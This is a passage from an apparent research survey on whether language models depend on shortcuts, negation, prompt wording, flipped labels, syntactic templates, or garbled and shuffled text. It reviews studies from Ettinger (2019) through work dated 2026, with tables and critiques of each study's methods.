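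Balepur and colleagues describe a clear case of a shortcut in their 2025 study of reasoning models. One ARC question asked which of four items would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle.

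They also added "I don't know" as a fifth option, a sensible choice when there is no question to answer. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on ARC fell only from 52.9% to 48.5%, and the other models tested also stayed far above chance. However, the prompt had encouraged guessing by telling the models to use any strategy necessary. With a more standard prompt, accuracy fell slightly for the Gemini models and GPT-5 Mini, mainly because they declined to answer more often.

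### Shortcuts that a partial test misses

If a model does well on half of the input, the dataset contains some usable pattern, but a model can do badly on half of the input even when the dataset contains one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by building a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. When the premise contained A, the label was entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D and contradiction if it contained F. When the premise contained C, B meant contradiction, D entailment and F neutral. A third premise code worked the same way. Each code word alone is compatible with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence can only guess, while a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding any of the other words.

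SNLI contains a natural example. A BERT classifier that was given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly switched from entailment to contradiction. The most similar training examples were pairs in which a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis. A camera does make crying a little less likely, since people usually smile for photographs, but the word alone is hardly enough to establish a contradiction.

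The same caution applies to the cue-free items of 2026. Their writers avoided the known cues in the hypothesis, and the hypothesis-only classifier scored just 41.9% on them. Yet the LLMs kept 37% to 57% of their above-chance performance when every noun was removed. The models may have inferred part of the meaning from the remaining verbs and adjectives, or they may have used patterns of overlap between the two sentences. A hypothesis-only test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

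## Negations, misleading instructions and familiar sentence patterns

Deleting nouns or premises removes part of a text's meaning. Adding "not" leaves a complete, grammatical sentence that means something else, so the right answer changes. Swapping two nouns often does the same, but fine-tuned classifiers mostly predicted the same label after the swap. Researchers have run similar tests on pretrained models and LLMs, using negated questions, instructions for the wrong task and worked examples with wrong labels.

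### "A robin is not a bird"

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave two sizes of BERT unfinished sentences from a 1983 psychology experiment. Each sentence had a true ending and a false one. After "A robin is a", both models gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree", and they ranked the true ending higher in all the other affirmative sentences too. They still ranked "bird" above "tree" after "A robin is not a", where "tree" is the true ending, and they ranked the false ending higher in every other negated sentence. The larger model's top guess for the negated robin sentence was "robin", followed by "bird".

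BERT did much better on sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very difficult/easy". The larger model preferred the true ending in all the natural negated sentences, but there were only a few. Ettinger suspects that such sentences are more common in the training text. Hardly anyone writes that a robin is not a tree, so learning to predict likely words does little to favour that ending. A fast electrical response in the human brain shows the same preference for "bird" after "A robin is not a", although people can still judge the sentence false.

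*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) reports a larger test with 42,867 negated statements of fact. BERT predicted "fly" after "Birds can" with a log-probability of −0.5, and after "Birds cannot" with −0.3. If these are natural logarithms, its confidence rose from about 0.61 to 0.74. Confidence was usually somewhat lower on negated statements, but no single threshold separated the true completions from the false ones.

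The overall figures are less extreme than this example. In the two largest groups of facts, the larger BERT kept its top guess for 45% and 54% of the negated statements. It had no way to decline to answer, and many negated statements have no obvious completion. BERT could also be very sensitive to a word that should not matter. When the researchers put a wrong answer in front of a statement, as in "Talk? Birds can", BERT answered "talk". On facts it had previously completed correctly, such words lowered its accuracy by 30 to 100 percentage points, depending on the group.

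Kassner and Schütze also pretrained a BERT model on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorised the sentences it saw but got only about 20% of new ones right. When fine-tuned to label sentences true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. BERT can therefore learn what "not" does if its training requires it, at least in a very simple language.

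### Negation in current models

In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), Rezaei and Blanco suggested that larger models might handle negation better, but results from 2026 show that commercial LLMs still have trouble with it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues built 105,048 pairs of questions from six datasets. The questions in each pair differ only by a negation, as in "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" Any other city would be a correct answer to the second question. When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one.

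| Model | Original questions answered correctly (%) | Same answer after negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 |

When the models changed their answers, they nearly always gave an answer of the right kind, such as another city. The six openly released models repeated an answer more often when they had originally been more confident in it. One might expect the opposite, since a model that confidently predicts the capital has the information needed to avoid naming it.

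However, these questions are strange, and someone who asks what is not the capital of India may have mistyped. Some repeated answers may therefore be reasonable guesses at what the user meant. This explanation is less plausible for "by no means", another negation in the study, because nobody types it by accident. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to remove ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but told it not to reject a question for being unnatural. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, including its own. In a check on 240 of Gemma's answers, its judgments agreed with the human majority 96% of the time. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

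*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) shows that a negation can affect a model's word scores without changing its answer. The study gave six openly released LLMs 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and the same sentence with "can". For each prompt, it compared the raw scores of two candidate words, one correct for each version. The models scored the correct word higher in 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the negation moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. For example, the lead of "bird" over the other candidate might fall from 5 points after "can fly" to 2 after "cannot fly", in which case the model would still answer "bird".

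Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with the topic regardless of the negation. When they stopped these heads from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many layers and reported the best result.

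Yoon's team found that the correction was often too weak. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention head that helps retrieve the original answer normally gives over a third of its attention to words like "Spain" in a question about Spain's capital. After a negation, this share fell to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when it repeated the original one. The team also found neurons that promote alternatives, and doubling the negation's effect on them changed the answer in about 41% of the failed cases. This suggests that many repeated answers come from an incomplete correction rather than from the model treating "not" as a typing error.

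They then trained Gemma to make larger corrections where it had been more confident. The training target extends the change that the negation already causes in the raw scores:

target = s + β × (s_neg − s), with β ≥ 1

Here s is a word's score after the original question and s_neg is its score after the negated one. Suppose "Madrid" and "Paris" score 10 and 6 originally, and 8 and 7 after the negation, so "Madrid" still scores higher. With β = 2 the targets become 6 and 8, which puts "Paris" ahead by 2. β is set to the smallest value that gives an alternative a chosen margin, and that margin is larger when the model's original lead was larger. After this training on one dataset, the share of answers that changed rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on that dataset and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five. Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning changed about as many answers,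 but the model then repeatedly gave the same few alternatives.

Success on one negation test may be a poor predictor of success on another. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, report that BERT and RoBERTa exceed 99% on parts of two negation datasets after fine-tuning on them. On CondaQA, a harder set of questions about passages with negations, a fine-tuned BERT got 46.8% right. Extra training to predict whether the next sentence contains a negation raised this to at most 50.1%. This training helped more when it used negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "unable" or "careless", than when it used "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that LLMs' accuracy on the same content also differed greatly depending on whether a prefix or "not" expressed the negation.

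### Instructions for the wrong task

An instruction can also change what counts as a right answer. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether models respond differently when the instruction describes a different task. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates that combine a premise and a hypothesis from RTE, an NLI dataset with two labels, with other text.

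| Kind of template | Text added to the premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that…? |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as…? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. |
| Null | (nothing) |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Most received between 4 and 256 labelled examples. With irrelevant templates they learned the task as fast as with proper instructions. Misleading templates gave mixed results. The largest version of T5 did significantly worse with both kinds than with proper instructions, but for every other model at least one kind made no significant difference.

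The labelled examples weaken this evidence, because a sensible person given an instruction about sports news would still go by the labels if they clearly followed entailment. A test without examples is more telling. T0++, a model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, scored 78% both when the text between premise and hypothesis was "Is that grammatically correct?" and when it was "Are we justified in saying". If it had judged grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences are grammatical. It still scored 72% when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

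T0++ may have responded to a familiar format, two passages followed by a yes-or-no answer, by doing the task that usually goes with it. But the instructions still had some effect. When given no examples, T0++ was the only model that did significantly better on average with proper instructions than with every other kind of template. It also had the broadest training on instructions, so newer chatbots, which have had much more, may be even more sensitive to instructions.

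The answer words affected the models much more strongly. With 32 examples, requiring ALBERT to answer "no" for entailment and "yes" otherwise lowered its median accuracy by 22.2 points. A smaller T0 model learned faster when it was asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and had to answer "yes" or "no" than when it was given a correct instruction but had to answer "cat" or "dog". The usual meaning of "yes" and "no" apparently helped it more than a description of the task.

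### Worked examples with wrong labels

LLMs can pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels of these examples with random ones. They tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. They used each model both to predict the label from the text and to find the label that made the text most probable.

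Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show what the texts look like, which labels are available and how to format the answer.

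*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) disputes the conclusion that correct labels hardly matter. Its analysis covers 17 classification datasets and fits a straight line to accuracy as the labels get worse:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

The average slope β₁ was 0.309 when models predicted labels directly, so going from all correct labels to half correct would lower accuracy by about 15 points. Slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest was on a hate speech dataset, where the model GPT-J did up to 80 points worse with all labels wrong than with all labels right. Averages over many datasets had hidden such cases. Slopes were low on tasks the models could barely do, because there was little accuracy to lose.

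Random labels are a weak test of whether a model follows its examples, because they contain no rule to follow. A person who saw good and bad reviews marked "positive" at random would probably assume that someone had been careless, and would use the word in its normal sense. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a test with a consistent rule, in which every negative review in the prompt is marked "positive" and every positive one "negative". The test still scores answers against the normal labels, so a model that follows the examples should score well below 50%.

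Small models kept giving the normal labels when the examples reversed them. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored 9.7%. GPT-3 fell only to about chance. Training on instructions made models less likely to reverse their answers. The accuracy of the PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below chance. A model that keeps the normal labels may still be using the examples, but have to choose between the rule they contain and what "positive" means.

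Later papers also found flipped labels harder to learn than normal ones, but their conclusions about small models conflict. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually predicted flipped labels significantly less well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), an LLM needed many more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small LLMs cannot flip their labels at all, but in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with little over a billion parameters learned flipped tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a model on a flipped task in which it had to answer "no" if a series of steps led back to the start and "yes"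 if it did not. The model struggled badly with examples alone but did much better after fine-tuning.

### When the grammar of a question suggests the answer

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) investigated whether models link subject areas to syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If geography questions often have this form, a model might learn to answer any question of this form with a place. In the paper's main example, a trained model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

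They compare five types of prompt.

| Type | Example | Same template | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | yes | yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | yes | yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | yes | no |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | yes | no |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | no | yes |

Their diagnosis requires a model to do well on prompts that keep the template and the meaning, and much worse when the same fact appears in a template from another subject area, or domain. If both conditions hold, high scores on the antonym and disfluent prompts indicate that the model relies on grammar rather than on particular words.

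For a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples made from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own template, worded vaguely so that it would not give away the domain. The template for countries, for example, used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-trained models. Only the original answer counts as correct, even for altered prompts that it no longer answers.

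| Model and template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, same domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B, other domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B, same domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, other domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, same domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B, other domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

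The models gave the original answer to antonym prompts about as often as to synonym prompts, even though the antonym prompts reversed the meaning. A template from another domain lowered the score on exact prompts by 0.41 to 0.54. Larger models were affected at least as much.

The disfluent prompts keep the sequence of parts of speech but use random words. The models gave the original answer to them only 13% to 24% of the time, so the result for "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical. This suggests that grammar alone does not produce the answer. The models seem to need some familiar or related words as well as the pattern, and antonyms may be related closely enough.

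The vague wording also makes the drop between domains hard to interpret. A person can have "a fundamental association" with a birthplace, a profession and a native language, and in the training data the template was often the only sign of which one to give. A model that receives the template for genres could reasonably treat a country as the wrong kind of answer. The experiment clearly shows that models can learn to treat a sentence pattern as part of the question, but the training nearly required it.

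Memorised pairs can't explain the drop, because a model that answers "France" whenever it sees "Paris" would score equally high in every template. They may explain why the models still got 40% to 51% of exact prompts right in the wrong template.

The models could also be repairing odd prompts, just as a reader might assume that "Where is Paris undefined?" was meant to ask where Paris is. But a model that works out the intended meaning should do at least as well on a paraphrase, which needs no repair. The smallest model scored 0.90 on antonyms and 0.53 on paraphrases. The gap was much smaller for the largest model (0.93 against 0.84), so repair is a more plausible explanation for its scores.

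Shaib and colleagues then tested models they had not trained on the artificial data, using templates from FlanV2, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. The results below are for Sentiment140, where the model judges the sentiment of tweets.

| Model | Synonym, same → other domain | Antonym, same → other domain | Disfluent, same → other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 |
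| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

These drops are weaker evidence than they look. Shaib and colleagues could not tell which items and templates the models had seen together, so they counted a template as "same domain" if the model had answered the exact version correctly and as "other domain" if it had not. A model that gets a question right will usually still get it right when a word or two is replaced with a synonym, and one that gets it wrong will often stay wrong. The synonym scores would therefore drop even if no model had linked a template to a domain. Only OLMo 2 is known to have been trained on these tasks, and the researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

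## Garbled text that models can still read

Some text that looks like noise still has a recoverable meaning. For example, "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" unscrambles to "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". A model that reads the scrambled version and names Rahm as the winner has used the meaning of the sentence, but from the outside it behaves just like a classifier that gives the same label after its input has been turned into nonsense. Since 2023, researchers have found several kinds of damaged text from which LLMs can recover all or part of the original meaning, sometimes better than people can.

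### Scrambled letters and characters

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, took 418 sentences from recent news, which LLMs were unlikely to have memorised, scrambled the letters within each word, and asked the models to restore the original sentences. This is harder for an LLM than it may seem, because a scrambled word splits into quite different tokens from the original.

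They scored the results by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

recovery rate = 1 − (distance from restored text to original) / (distance from scrambled text to original)

If a scrambled sentence is 40 changes away from the original and the model's version is 2 changes away, the recovery rate is 95%. GPT-4 scored above 95% even when every letter could move. The other models came fairly close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but fell far behind when those letters could move too.

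The team also scrambled 346 news passages and asked multiple-choice questions about them. A model might answer some of these from general knowledge or by ruling out unlikely options, so the researchers measured accuracy on a control version with random letters in place of the original ones. They then calculated how much of the passage's benefit over this control remained after scrambling. The measure is like Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's R, but its baseline is accuracy on random letters instead of the score expected from guessing.

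With scrambled passages, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the benefit it got from intact passages over random letters, so its answers depended on information that the scrambled text still contained. On mathematical word problems, where the digits stayed intact, scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

Scrambled words are recoverable partly because few English words are anagrams of each other. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the exceptions among the 1.09 million different words in the British National Corpus. Scrambling only the middle letters makes 1,372 words indistinguishable from another word, as with "form" and "from". The count rises to 13,904, or 1.27% of the vocabulary, when all the letters are scrambled.

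The second figure understates the problem, because the ambiguous words include very common ones such as "who" and "how". Multiplying their number by their average frequency gives about 36 million occurrences in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. Readers of fully scrambled text must rely heavily on context. When Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous words in otherwise intact sentences, BERT picked the correct word from the candidates about 97% of the time. Some of that success may reflect word frequency, since "with" is far more common than "whit".

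They also trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text with the letters of longer words in alphabetical order. When the first and last letters stayed in place, the model averaged 0.675 on the GLUE tasks, compared with 0.712 for one trained on normal text. With four times as much training, it reached 0.709. The model trained on fully sorted words stayed at 0.694 however long it trained, which suggests that full sorting destroys some information. The comparison slightly favors the sorted text, because the model trained on normal text got no extra training. Alphabetical sorting is also easier to learn than random scrambling, since it gives a word the same new spelling every time.

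According to 2025 research that Sperduti and Moreo summarise, the form of a scrambled word matters more to LLMs than its context does.

Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, tested recovery on a smaller scale, with 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each has one conventional order, so a program can check whether a model has restored it. The researchers gave twelve LLMs all 23 other orders of each expression. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models restored 12% to 31% of them. People restored 46.5% to 88.6%, depending on the script. Asking the models to reason first usually helped, and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20.1% to 62.2%.

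The models did best when the most informative characters stayed close to their usual neighbours, much as RoBERTa did on shuffled sentences. The writing system also mattered. The models restored 25.2% of the expressions in simplified Chinese, whose characters have meanings of their own, but only 5.7% in Korean, whose characters stand for syllables. The Korean result is barely above the roughly 4% expected from picking one of the other 23 orders at random.

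Models often explained a scrambled expression correctly without restoring its exact order, which is a stricter test than recovering its meaning. Their wrong explanations could also sound plausible. One Chinese idiom combines the characters for "topple", "state", "topple" and "city" to describe a woman's extreme beauty. Given the scrambled characters, DeepSeek-V3 explained the idiom correctly, while Qwen-3-8B wrote that it refers to the fall of states and cities.

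### Strings found by searching

Cao's and Kang's teams scrambled text without regard to how a model would react. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched instead for strings that look like noise to people but that LLMs can translate back into the original sentence. For a sentence S, they wanted the string x with the highest value of

Σ log P(S | x, request to translate x)

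where the sum runs over two small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search starts by shuffling the words of the sentence and inserting exclamation marks. It then uses gradients to find replacement tokens that should make the original sentence a more probable translation. From these it builds many candidates, each with one token changed, keeps the best and repeats the process.

One original sentence was about Carly, who collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with fourteen. The garbled version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly" and continues with fragments of code and German.

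The team also tested the strings as context for ordinary English questions, because translating such a string back doesn't prove that a model can use it for anything else. Models can answer many factual questions without any context, so the team had GPT-3.5 write 100 short texts about organisations and people that don't exist, such as a company called EcoGardens that launched a sustainable packaging initiative. No model could have learned about the initiative in pretraining, so a correct answer had to come from the context or a lucky guess.

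A second set contained 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The shuffled contexts are the starting points of the search, with exclamation marks inserted.

| Context | Invented facts | Simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| natural | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| shuffled | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| garbled | 0.80 | 0.54 |

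The models could have answered many of the questions about invented facts by picking out keywords. For example, the question of which company had launched a new sustainable packaging initiative repeats almost everything in the context except the company's name, so a model only has to find something in the garbled string that looks like a name. The strings usually kept such words. When the researchers barred the original words from the search, the results got much worse.

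The shuffled contexts kept all the original words, so keyword extraction doesn't easily explain why they did worse. The scoring may be part of the reason, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact keywords expected, and the search had favoured strings from which a model could reproduce the original wording.

In the arithmetic problems, the answer doesn't appear in the context. To find the total number of arms in Carly's collection, a model has to multiply seven starfish by five arms each and add fourteen for the seastar. This requires it to match each number to what it counts, as well as find the numbers. Accuracy was twice as high on the garbled contexts as on the shuffled ones, so the search had evidently preserved or added clues about how the words and numbers fit together. Accuracy was still well below that on natural text, because the models recovered the meaning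 of many strings but not all.

Duan and colleagues also made a less convincing comparison. They kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens with the highest importance scores, and Llama 3 70B got at most 24% of the arithmetic problems right, compared with 75% for the garbled strings. But in their published example, even the 70% version leaves out the number 14, and nobody could solve the problem without it. The low scores therefore don't show that the model would fail if it had all the necessary keywords.

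The researchers also fine-tuned three pretrained models on 1,000 instructions paired with good answers. In one version they replaced the instructions with garbled strings but left the answers in normal English. GPT-4o then compared the replies of models trained on garbled instructions with those of models trained on normal ones. The models trained on garbled instructions won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the comparisons, an average of 49.7%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

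A model can learn a lot about how to reply from the answers alone, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that garbled instructions are as useful as normal ones. Models trained with random tokens or nothing instead of instructions did clearly worse in the comparisons, but on a separate collection of benchmarks the gap was sometimes small. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.605 after training on either normal or garbled instructions and 0.582 after training with none.

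Duan and colleagues did not test how well people can read the strings. People might be able to work some of them out, since they contain many of the original words. The search selected strings that models could decode, so the results don't show how models treat noise in general.

### Shuffled reasoning

Many current LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this text a model needs to state its answer. They had three openly released models solve problems, then altered each model's reasoning and gave it back to that model with the original problem. They also began the model's answer with words such as "Thus, the answer is", which it had to complete immediately, to keep it from solving the problem again.

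The problems came from AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (advanced multiple-choice science) and CodeElo (programming). Each cell below gives the accuracy of OLMo 3.1 32B, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, in that order.

| Reasoning text | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | CodeElo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 78.0 / 91.3 / 88.7 | 58.1 / 71.2 / 78.8 | 55.9 / 50.3 / 63.5 |
| lines shuffled | 78.0 / 90.9 / 89.7 | 55.6 / 71.2 / 78.8 | 46.3 / 43.4 / 61.0 |
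| all words shuffled | 77.7 / 62.2 / 89.7 | 48.0 / 55.6 / 69.7 | 0.3 / 31.1 / 27.2 |
| random words | 0.0 / 3.3 / 2.7 | 22.2 / 38.9 / 47.5 | 14.8 / 21.3 / 20.6 |
| none | 0.0 / 4.0 / 0.0 | 35.9 / 44.4 / 47.0 | 7.6 / 21.8 / 0.0 |

On AIME, shuffling every word left accuracy between 62% and 90%, while random words reduced it to between 0% and 3%. Accuracy therefore depended on the words of the reasoning but, in at least two of three cases, hardly on their order.

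The simplest explanation is that the answer was still readable in the shuffled text. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and models tend to repeat their final answer. In one published example, the reasoning contains the answer, 70, seven times. A model can therefore find the likely answer among the shuffled words without following the argument.

Some other results fit this explanation. When the researchers masked every occurrence of the answer but left the reasoning in order, GPT-OSS fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. This drop probably understates how much the model relied on finding the answer, because the masked text can leave it one easy step away. In the example, the reasoning still includes the sum 21+49, which gives 70. Masking the answer and also shuffling all the words would settle the question, but the study does not include this test.

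Programming problems come close to such a test, because the answer is a whole program, which no single word can reveal. Word shuffling lowered scores much more on these problems. OLMo's fell from 55.9% to 0.3%, below its score with no reasoning.

The models didn't just pick the number that occurred most often. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and GPT-OSS's accuracy on word-shuffled reasoning stayed at 62% to 65%. They conclude that the remaining numbers and formulas point the model to the right answer. They may be right, but 123 had nothing to do with the problems and was probably easy to rule out. A wrong answer that resulted from a plausible mistake would be a better test.

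The comparison with random words also has a weakness. The researchers drew replacement words in proportion to how often each occurred in "the reasoning chain", which could mean either the same text or all the texts together. If they used the same text, many copies of the answer should have remained, and it would be hard to explain why accuracy fell almost to zero.

Intermediate text can also help a model without containing any relevant information. Chen and colleagues summarise *Let's think dot by dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) as finding that models can do well on demanding tasks when meaningless filler replaces the reasoning, because the filler gives them more computation before they answer. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) similarly found that the facts in worked examples of reasoning were mostly unnecessary as long as the examples kept their pattern.

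Extra computation can't explain the AIME results, since random words provide it too. But the work on filler shows that a model may also keep its answer because it didn't need the altered text, as with the shortened example prompts, and not because it ignored the meaning or recovered it. In that case the model isn't wrong to keep its answer, but the written reasoning may not explain how it got there.

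### Nonsense words and invented languages

Text with scrambled words or shuffled reasoning still contains the original letters or words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) removed much more by replacing nearly all nouns, verbs and other content words with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They kept the word order, numbers, endings such as "-ed" and small words such as "the" and "of". Each invented word always stood for the same original word.

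One passage explained that US federal law takes priority over state law. The altered version included the clause "sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Gemini 2.5 Pro's translation explained the legal principle accurately, but its example was about labels on cigarettes or some other regulated product, while the original example was about labels on hearing aids.

The same thing happened with a news item about an American football player, published on the day of the test. Gemini recognised "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards. It also worked out that a team was offering a one-year deal for $12 million, but it named the wrong teams.

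In a third case, someone had bought a Dutch breakfast bacon and asked online whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated this as a question about the flavour enhancer MSG from a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", it produced a question about smoked beef from a Dutch supermarket. The first translation had kept the outline of the story, in which a couple buy something unfamiliar, try it at home and then worry about the label, but the name of the product was no longer in the text.

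In a larger follow-up, *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.1 translate garbled versions of 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They compared embeddings of the translations and the originals, where a similarity of 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random other passage of the same kind. The translations therefore recovered more than the style of the originals, but most were far from exact.

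Memory explains some of the best results. A passage from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99, and the model translated perfectly only texts it had seen in training. In nine pairs of passages on matching topics, texts from the training data averaged 0.69 and unpublished student essays averaged 0.61. The difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a modest advantage for texts the model had seen. Memory isn't necessary for a good translation, since one of the unpublished essays scored 0.92.

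The researchers told the model to be specific and to avoid words like "something" or "someone". Because they had asked for a best guess, the wrong details are poor evidence of overconfidence. The instruction also means that readers can't tell from a fluent, detailed translation which details the model recovered and which it invented.

People can do some of this too. An English speaker told that "the gostak distims the doshes" knows that doshes are things one can distim. People also draw on the form of an invented word, for instance when it resembles a familiar one. According to *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), LLMs show little sensitivity to word form. The translation experiments used invented words with little resemblance to real ones, so the models had to rely mainly on the structure of the text and on world knowledge.

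In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of fictional languages in ordinary English and asked models to follow them without examples of the output. The rules went against common patterns in real text, so a model that merely continued with familiar wording would tend to get them wrong. One group of tasks tested whether a model used a feature because the instructions asked for it or only because the prompt mentioned it.

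They ran GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and a Qwen model with and without step-by-step reasoning, collecting 50 outputs for each rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied widely, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced the output. These results are from the first part of an unfinished project, and the researchers claim only that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction despite the pull of common wording. Still, the results show that strange-looking text doesn't always make a model fall back on a familiar answer.

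### When a stable answer is a fault

If a model keeps its answer after an edit that seems to destroy the text's meaning, its behaviour counts as meaning-insensitive only if the meaning can't be recovered from what remains. Text that people find unreadable may not meet this condition, since GPT-4 can restore sentences that most people would struggle with.

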